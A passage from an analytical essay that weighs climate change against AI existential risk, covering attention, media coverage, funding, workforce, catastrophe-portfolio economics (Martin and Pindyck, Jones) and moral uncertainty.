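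One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after the same correction. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that there is no consistent sign of distraction, at least immediately after people read a few headlines, though months of warnings could have a different effect.

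In a University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The participants could give every harm a high rating, but an editor with one front page or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose among them.

The experiments also don't show whether AI stories affect concern about climate change. The researchers asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article gives no result for that question. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read about extinction by AI and then measured their concern about the climate. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. It could also give each participant a few dollars to divide between a climate charity and other causes, since people may keep saying they care about a problem after they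 have stopped acting on it.

Worry about AI might increase worry about the climate. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, a larger share than for air travel or meat production. A person who objects to a new data centre may be worried about both its gas turbines and the chatbots it runs, so some attention to AI is also attention to the climate.

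Talk of extinction may also be too weak to take attention from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that it has not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this before the resignations and hacking incidents of 2026, which brought the risk of extinction far more publicity.

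### Has AI pushed the climate out of the news?

Anna Kulikova and Maxwell Boykoff report in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* (2026) that media coverage of climate change has fallen by almost 40% worldwide since its peak in autumn 2021, and by much more in Europe. Boykoff leads the University of Colorado observatory that produces the most widely used count. The American figures in the table come from Grist's *The planet is overheating. Why is the news looking away?* and Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026), which uses a count by the media watchdog FAIR. The worldwide figure for 2025 comes from University of Colorado Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026).

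| What researchers counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US online news items containing "climate change" | 1.9% (January–March 2021) | 1.1% (January–March 2026) | −42% |
| New York Times articles mentioning the subject | 646 (October 2021) | 221 (January 2026) | −66% |
| Climate coverage on the main US broadcast networks | 2024 | 2025 | −35% |
| Climate coverage worldwide | 2024 | 2025 | −14% |
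| Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least weekly | 35% (2022) | 17% (December 2025) | −51% |

The New York Times figure exaggerates the decline because it compares the month before a major UN climate conference with an ordinary January. FAIR makes a better comparison, using the same three months in both years. Searching for a phrase also misses articles about heatwaves or solar power that never use it, and some outlets may now be avoiding the phrase.

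AI can't explain the start of the decline in climate coverage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the peak. It could have contributed later, but so could many other things. Grist mentions the constant news from the Trump administration, the administration's threats to broadcasters, the war on Iran and editors' belief that readers are tired of climate change. The Washington Post laid off most of its climate team in early 2026, a few months after CBS did the same. Covering Climate Now campaigns for more climate coverage, but its report *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026), which draws on conversations with more than 30 climate journalists, also lists outlets that still cover the subject heavily, including the Guardian, Bloomberg and the New York Times. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) points out that climate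 has always had a small share of the news.

These counts don't identify which topics replaced climate coverage, so they can't show whether AI did. Researchers could test this better by checking whether a newspaper's climate coverage drops in the weeks when its AI coverage jumps, after allowing for wars and elections. September 2026 would be a good month to study, but FAIR's count stops in March.

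Public concern has been much steadier than coverage. Kulikova and Boykoff cite a 2025 survey in which 85% of Europeans called climate change a serious problem. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) found that attitudes in eight countries had stagnated. Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's surveys on the subject, told Grist that the number of Americans who are worried and want emissions cut has hardly changed. Yet climate change ranks 24th of 25 issues for American voters because other issues have overtaken it. For liberal Democrats, he named the protection of democracy, the treatment of immigrants and disruption to government services, but not AI. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), however, lists AI among the issues at the centre of this year's American election campaign, along with high prices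 and conflict in the Middle East.

Leaders' time is even scarcer. Harlan writes that AI has left climate activists competing for limited political attention. His example, the September meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, is weak because Donald Trump calls climate change a hoax and would be unlikely to have discussed it even without AI. AI is more likely to displace climate change in governments that care about both, where the same ministers and science advisers handle both.

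### Did the money move?

Funding for climate start-ups has fallen relative to funding for AI start-ups. According to the research firm Crunchbase, AI companies raised about $100 billion from venture investors in 2024, about 80% more than in 2023, and over $200 billion in 2025. Sightline Climate counted $40.5 billion of venture and growth investment in climate technology in 2025.

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for all of the decline in climate investment. Funding for climate start-ups fell by 30% in 2023, but venture funding as a whole fell by 38%, as rising interest rates had made investors cautious. AI could have had more effect in 2024. Total venture funding rose by about 3% while AI's share jumped, so funding for everything else fell by roughly 14%, the same as the fall in climate funding. The match could be a coincidence, since the figures come from two firms that count different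 deals, and some companies count as both AI and climate. In 2025 climate investment rose by 8% even as AI investment doubled.

To prove that AI takes investment from climate technology, someone would have to know what investors would have done without AI. They might have backed battery companies or bought government bonds. One way to find out would be to compare funds that can invest in both AI and climate technology with funds restricted to climate technology. If AI is drawing money away, the first group should have cut its climate investments more.

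Venture capital makes up about 2% of total climate finance, so even a large loss of it would have little direct effect on the total. Other investors fund solar farms and power lines. The harm would come later, as fewer new ways to make cement or steel were developed. AI companies also put money into clean energy. In 2024, Google agreed to buy electricity from small nuclear reactors that Kairos Power plans to build, which helps Kairos raise money.

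Climate change and AI safety come closest to competing directly in philanthropy. Donors gave very roughly $100 million to AI safety in 2024, compared with the $6–10 billion a year that 80,000 Hours estimates for climate change. If every dollar for AI safety had come out of climate budgets, those budgets would have shrunk by only 1 or 2%. Much of the AI safety money came from Coefficient Giving, which has never made climate change one of its main causes.

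A few donors give to both. The Packard Foundation helped to found ClimateWorks, a large funder of climate groups, in 2008. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in promising $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public, mainly in areas such as work, education and democracy. There is no public information on whether Packard would otherwise have given its share to climate groups. Bill Gates has moved further from climate work, cutting dozens of jobs at his Breakthrough Energy organisation in March 2025, but he chose to emphasise global health instead.

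AI philanthropy may soon be much larger, which would make these proportions out of date. Most of the new money will probably come from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies, including OpenAI's foundation. They did not have this money before the AI boom, so they could not have given it to climate groups then.

### Did the engineers move?

Individual engineers and scientists have moved in both directions. Yoshua Bengio turned from climate applications to AI safety, and after the layoffs at big technology companies in 2022 and 2023, some software engineers joined climate start-ups. Determining which flow is larger would require the career histories of thousands of engineers, showing who left climate work, where they went and whether departures rose after ChatGPT appeared. Companies such as LinkedIn have suitable data, but no published study seems to have used them for this purpose.

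Total employment in renewable energy is a poor measure of whether people are leaving climate work for AI. Growth in the International Renewable Energy Agency's count of renewable energy jobs slowed from 18% in 2023 to about 2% in 2024, just as AI hiring rose sharply. But most of those workers make, install or maintain equipment, and nearly half are in China, so few of them could have left to train language models.

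Figures on graduates have a similar weakness. Stanford University's AI Index reports that 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. "Industry" includes companies that forecast wind power as well as OpenAI, and nobody asked the graduates what they would have done otherwise.

AI safety has too few workers to have taken a large share of those in renewable energy. Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If all of them had come from renewable energy, that industry would have lost about one worker in 15,000. The loss could matter more in a small specialty such as machine learning for power grids, where a dozen departures would be noticeable.

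Most engineers who go into AI build products. Georgetown University researchers found that about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, and the share of people writing code for AI companies who work on safety may be no higher. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 engineers enter AI, with 980 building products and 20 working on safety, and that one in ten of each group would otherwise have worked on climate change. Climate work then loses 98 engineers to AI products and 2 to AI safety.

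Climate and AI projects also compete for workers who don't develop AI, such as electricians. In December 2025 the International Energy Agency reported that more than half of 700 energy companies, unions and training bodies were having critical trouble hiring. Electricians were among the workers in shortest supply. Data centres need them too, and a company rushing to open one can often pay more than a company that installs heat pumps.

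AI safety organisations, like climate employers, struggle to hire good machine-learning engineers because AI companies can usually outbid them. Both could recruit from the much larger number of engineers who now work on advertising, shopping and chatbots, rather than from each other.

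## How should effort be divided among several large risks?

A society should work on climate change and AI risk at the same time, because the best opportunities on each run out as more people take them. Each engineer doesn't have to split her time between the two. How much a society should spend on AI risk depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is in the next decade or two, and on whether money would do much to prevent it.

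### From one career to a whole society

Advice that is right for one engineer can be wrong if every engineer follows it. If they all moved into AI safety, for example, no one would be left to run the power grid. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* addresses this with the idea of a "world portfolio", the best possible division of everyone's effort among all social problems. It suggests that each person choose a problem that suits them and now gets far less than its ideal share of effort. 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed this advice.

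Under the earlier formula, one more person's contribution is proportional to V × t / n, where V is the problem's scale, t is its tractability and n is the number of people already working on it. In an ideal division, nobody could do more good by switching problems, so V × t / n must be the same for both. Each problem should therefore get workers roughly in proportion to its V × t.

Suppose warming will cause 24 million deaths by 2100 and AI 30 million in expectation, as in the earlier comparison. If the two problems are equally tractable, 56% of the people working on them should work on AI. If climate change is 100 times as tractable, only about 1% should. The actual share working on AI is about 0.06% if every renewable energy job counts as climate work, and 9% if only a hypothetical 100,000 of them do. So one engineer might do far more good by moving to AI even if the ideal division would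 keep nearly everyone on climate.

The advantage of joining a small field shrinks as more people join it. If a professional body persuaded 10,000 engineers to work on AI risk, the field would roughly double and the next newcomer could contribute about half as much. The same 10,000 would increase the renewable energy workforce by less than 0.1%.

People also suit different kinds of work, and 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits her better. That is far more than the measured differences in output between workers, but it includes differences between the jobs open to her. A group has a further reason to spread out, because one member can explore an unfamiliar problem and tell the others whether to follow. In a post on less-explored problems, 80,000 Hours reports that many of its advisers would put 5–20% of effective altruism's resources into issues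 the movement has mostly ignored, though that range is a guess rather than the output of a model.

### Why large projects can't be judged one at a time

Governments usually judge a project by whether its benefits exceed its costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this test can fail when a society faces several catastrophes and the projects to avert them are large enough to change how rich everyone is.

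Take two threats, say a pandemic and a climate catastrophe, each of which will certainly halve the world's future consumption unless people prevent it. If both happen, consumption falls to a quarter. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as

−(1 / consumption today + 1 / consumption later)

so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. Falling from 1 to 0.5 costs one unit of welfare, and falling from 0.5 to 0.25 costs two.

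| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert the pandemic alone. Averting it costs only 35%, so the project passes the usual cost-benefit test, and so does the climate project. Yet the best choice is to avert just one of the two catastrophes. Once the pandemic is averted, the future is twice as rich, and averting the climate catastrophe is worth only 33% of what people have left, which is less than it costs.

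Their full model lets catastrophes strike at random and more than once. For each catastrophe i, w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up permanently to avert it, and τ is the share they would actually have to give up. The number η, which is greater than 1, measures how much more a loss hurts when people are poor (it was 2 in the example above). Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into units of welfare:

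Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

B is the benefit of averting the catastrophe and K is the cost. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Averting nothing scores 1. Benefits add up, but costs multiply, because each new sacrifice hurts people whom the earlier ones have already made poorer.

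In one of their illustrations, η is 3. Averting the larger catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, and averting the smaller one is worth 20% and costs 10%. The Bs are 5.25 and 0.56, and the Ks are 0.56 and 0.23. Averting only the larger catastrophe scores 4.0, averting only the smaller one scores 1.3, and averting both scores 3.5. A society that is going to avert the larger one should also avert the smaller one only if

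B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

Here the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 6.25.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also be a mistake. In another illustration, averting the worst of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting each of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A society that could avert only one should choose the worst, for a score of 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41.

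### Does this apply to climate change and AI?

Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven threats: pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They did not include AI. They assumed that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of striking each year, would reduce consumption by 20% on average and would cost 4% of consumption to avert. If η is 2, a society should avert five of the seven and leave out climate change and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A high η favours climate work because it gives more weight to rare but very severe losses. They call their inputs speculative, and the result for climate change depends on η, so it does not justify abandoning climate policy.

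Their estimates also show how much climate policy should raise the benefit needed to justify an AI programme. If η is 2, B for climate change is 0.05, so an AI programme that costs 1% of consumption would have to be worth about 1.05% instead of 1%. If η is 4, it would have to be worth about 1.8%. This increase matters to a finance minister planning a vast programme, but hardly to one engineer, whose career is too small to change how rich the world is, or to today's AI safety field, which costs far less than 1% of the world's consumption.

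The model also fits extinction badly. In the model, the threat of one catastrophe makes averting another more valuable, because the survivors would be poor. Extinction leaves no survivors, so a 10% chance that AI soon kills everyone makes work that protects people later in the century about 10% less valuable. Martin and Pindyck also treat the death of a given share of the population as roughly equivalent to losing five times that share of consumption. This may be reasonable for a pandemic that kills 2% of people, but by the same conversion, killing a fifth of humanity would be like losing all consumption. *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) developed the treatment of deaths further and applied it to major pandemics.

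In practice, governments can only choose how much of warming or AI risk to prevent, a case Martin and Pindyck also considered. If the first steps against each catastrophe are very cheap and the last ones extremely expensive, a society should do some work on all of them. If each further step costs the same fraction of what people have left, it should usually prevent some catastrophes completely, ignore others and take partial measures against at most one. The first case seems closer to reality. Solar power is already cheap, but carbon-free aviation is still expensive, and basic security tests of AI systems are far easier than proving that a superintelligent system is safe.

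### How much is it worth spending on AI risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of their national income, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's national income per person.

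His model has one period, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If people spend a share x of national income on safety every year until then, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how well the money works. Jones assumes a ten-year period, a starting risk of 1% and a φ of one half. He sets α so that spending a whole year's income would remove half of the removable risk. People in the model care only about themselves and give no weight to future generations.

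The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including starting risks between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of income. In 65% of the runs, the best choice was to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was to spend nothing. Jones admits in Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

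One per cent of American income is about $290 billion a year, nearly 3,000 times what donors gave to AI safety worldwide in 2024. Dividing it among the fewer than 10,000 people who work on AI risk would give each about $30 million, more than they could spend well. But Jones also counts forgone income as spending in the comparison with COVID. A country that slowed AI down and accepted lower growth for a few years would be spending in this sense, without having to find a million safety researchers.

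The result depends heavily on the starting risk. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, optimal spending in his model is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI covers the period to 2100. If all of that risk fell in the next ten years, optimal spending would be about 5% of income a year. If it were spread evenly, the risk per decade would be only about 0.05%, and optimal spending would be zero. Large spending is therefore optimal in the model only if the risk is well above the superforecasters' estimate or will mostly come soon.

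Nobody has measured α either. Spending a year's national income might remove nearly all of the avoidable danger, or almost none of it if researchers don't know what to spend it on. Jones allows for this by trying a wide range of values, but he chose the range himself, so the 65% isn't the probability that large spending is justified.

Jones says his framework could also apply to existential risk from climate change. Toby Ord estimates that risk at 1 in 1,000, which is below the 0.24% threshold even if all of it falls in one decade, so under the same assumptions the model's optimal spending would be zero. This result has little bearing on climate policy as a whole, because the model leaves out the ordinary deaths and damage that make up most of the case for cutting emissions.

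In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them. They don't want democratic governments to rely on the argument from future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### Can each problem make the other worse?

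Climate change could increase AI risk by damaging relations between countries. 80,000 Hours notes that mistrust between great powers makes it harder for them to agree on arms control or the safe use of new technologies. If droughts and river disputes made India and China more hostile, for example, they would be less likely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The evidence linking climate change to conflict is mostly about conflict within poor countries, so the effect on AI agreements is speculation.

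Even a small effect of warming on AI risk could be large compared with warming's direct existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and that tension over the climate raises it to 10.1%. Warming would then add 1 in 1,000 to existential risk through AI alone, as much as Ord's estimate for climate change. But this is a weak reason for someone worried about AI to work on climate. A programme that prevented a tenth of the warming might remove a tenth of that extra risk, or 1 in 10,000. An AI programme could achieve the same reduction by removing one thousandth of the original 10%.

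Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can make other catastrophes more likely even if it becomes no more capable than it is now. They fear that an AI arms race could stop countries cooperating on other matters, draw money away from dealing with other dangers, and push states to neglect safety or build autonomous weapons. Big technology companies could also become too powerful for governments to regulate. All of this would make it harder for countries to agree on cutting emissions.

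Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their idea as a hypothesis and leave out how AI might help. Nobody has measured how AI rivalry affects climate policy. But if a ten-year wait before cutting emissions would cause about 9 million more deaths by 2100, as estimated earlier, even a one-year delay would cause about 900,000. An engineer working on climate therefore has a reason to want countries to cooperate on AI, even if she thinks machines will never escape human control.

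### Is the choice a false one?

Some people refuse to choose between the two problems because they think both have the same causes. Oil companies and AI companies keep the profits, while other people bear much of the risk. A country that holds back alone loses business to countries that don't, and no world body can make them all hold back. 80,000 Hours describes many of the world's biggest challenges as problems that everyone would be better off having solved, but that each country or company prefers to leave to others. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on world politics, likewise treats both as products of human activity rather than as external shocks.

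On this view, an engineer who works on only one of these risks is treating a symptom. Better institutions would reduce both dangers and others nobody has thought of yet, whereas a cheaper battery does nothing about the next dangerous technology. The view also explains why scientists' warnings have so often failed to change what governments do.

The diagnosis is largely right, but institutions aren't necessarily the best thing to work on. In 1987, governments with the same weaknesses agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Solar panels became cheap without any reform of international institutions. When engineers can provide a good substitute, countries give up less by cooperating, so technical work can make weak institutions sufficient.

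A reform that helps with both problems should get credit for both. Martin and Pindyck treat two catastrophes that one policy would avert as a single, more frequent catastrophe. A reform that prevented 2% of the 24 million climate deaths and 2% of the 30 million expected deaths from AI would save about 1.1 million lives. A specialised project that prevented 4% of the AI deaths would save 1.2 million. The general reform saves more lives only if it is more than about half as effective on each problem as specialised work would be. That is hard to achieve because an expert on methane rules may know nothing about testing AI models.

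80,000 Hours used to list better institutional decision-making as a problem. It removed the entry in June 2025 because it now considers this an approach to solving problems, and because mixing problems with approaches made comparisons confusing. The distinction is sensible for someone choosing a career, because a person who wants to improve institutions still has to decide whether to spend next year on a climate ministry or an AI regulator.

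Some people refuse to compare problems, but 80,000 Hours replies that they will still favour some over others, only "without thinking much about it". It accepts that one person can sometimes help with several problems at once. A few jobs combine work on climate change and AI risk, such as arranging clean power for data centres while pressing their owners to allow safety inspections. Most jobs don't, and a person has only one career. Voters and governments, though, often don't have to choose between the two. An engineer can design wind turbines, give a tenth of her salary to AI safety and vote for a candidate who takes both problems seriously.

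### Moral uncertainty

A person may be unsure about moral questions as well as facts. She might not know whether to count people who don't exist yet, or whether a death caused by someone else's pollution matters more than an accidental death. Whether it makes sense for her to divide her effort depends on how she handles this uncertainty.

One method is for an engineer to estimate how much good each option does under each moral view, then average the results, giving more weight to the views she finds more convincing. Suppose she gives 60% credence to a view on which a year of AI work does 10 units of good and a year of climate work does 1, and 40% to a view with those values reversed. The average is 6.4 units for AI and 4.6 for climate, so if she can take only one job, she should choose AI. A large group with the same doubts should divide its people between the two, because each extra worker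 on a problem does less good than the last. If each doubling of effort on a problem does as much good as the previous doubling, the best division is 58% on AI and 42% on climate.

One view can easily dominate the averages. If the first view includes trillions of future people, a year of AI work might be worth 10,000 units under it instead of 10. The average for AI then rises to about 6,000, and the group should put more than 99.9% of its people into AI, even though it still has 40% credence in the other view. There is also no obvious way to compare the units of two moral theories, so the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

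The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each moral view holds seats in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the members bargain. A view with 40% of the seats would usually win a substantial share of the money, however much value its opponents claim is at stake. This gives firmer support for dividing effort, but nobody has settled how the bargaining should work. Members might also prefer to trade, so that one side decides about careers and the other about donations.

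Neither method requires one person to split her own career. Five years on power grids and five on AI safety might leave her an expert in neither. Far more people already work on climate change than on AI safety, so if she thinks the world should divide its effort evenly between the two, she has a reason to work on AI safety full time.

For some people, moral uncertainty hardly affects the ranking. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who cared only about people alive today, but expected AI to transform the world by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and engineered pandemics first. Someone who thinks AI has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction might put climate change first even if she counts future generations. Better evidence on AI would help each of them decide what to do more than settling her moral doubts would.
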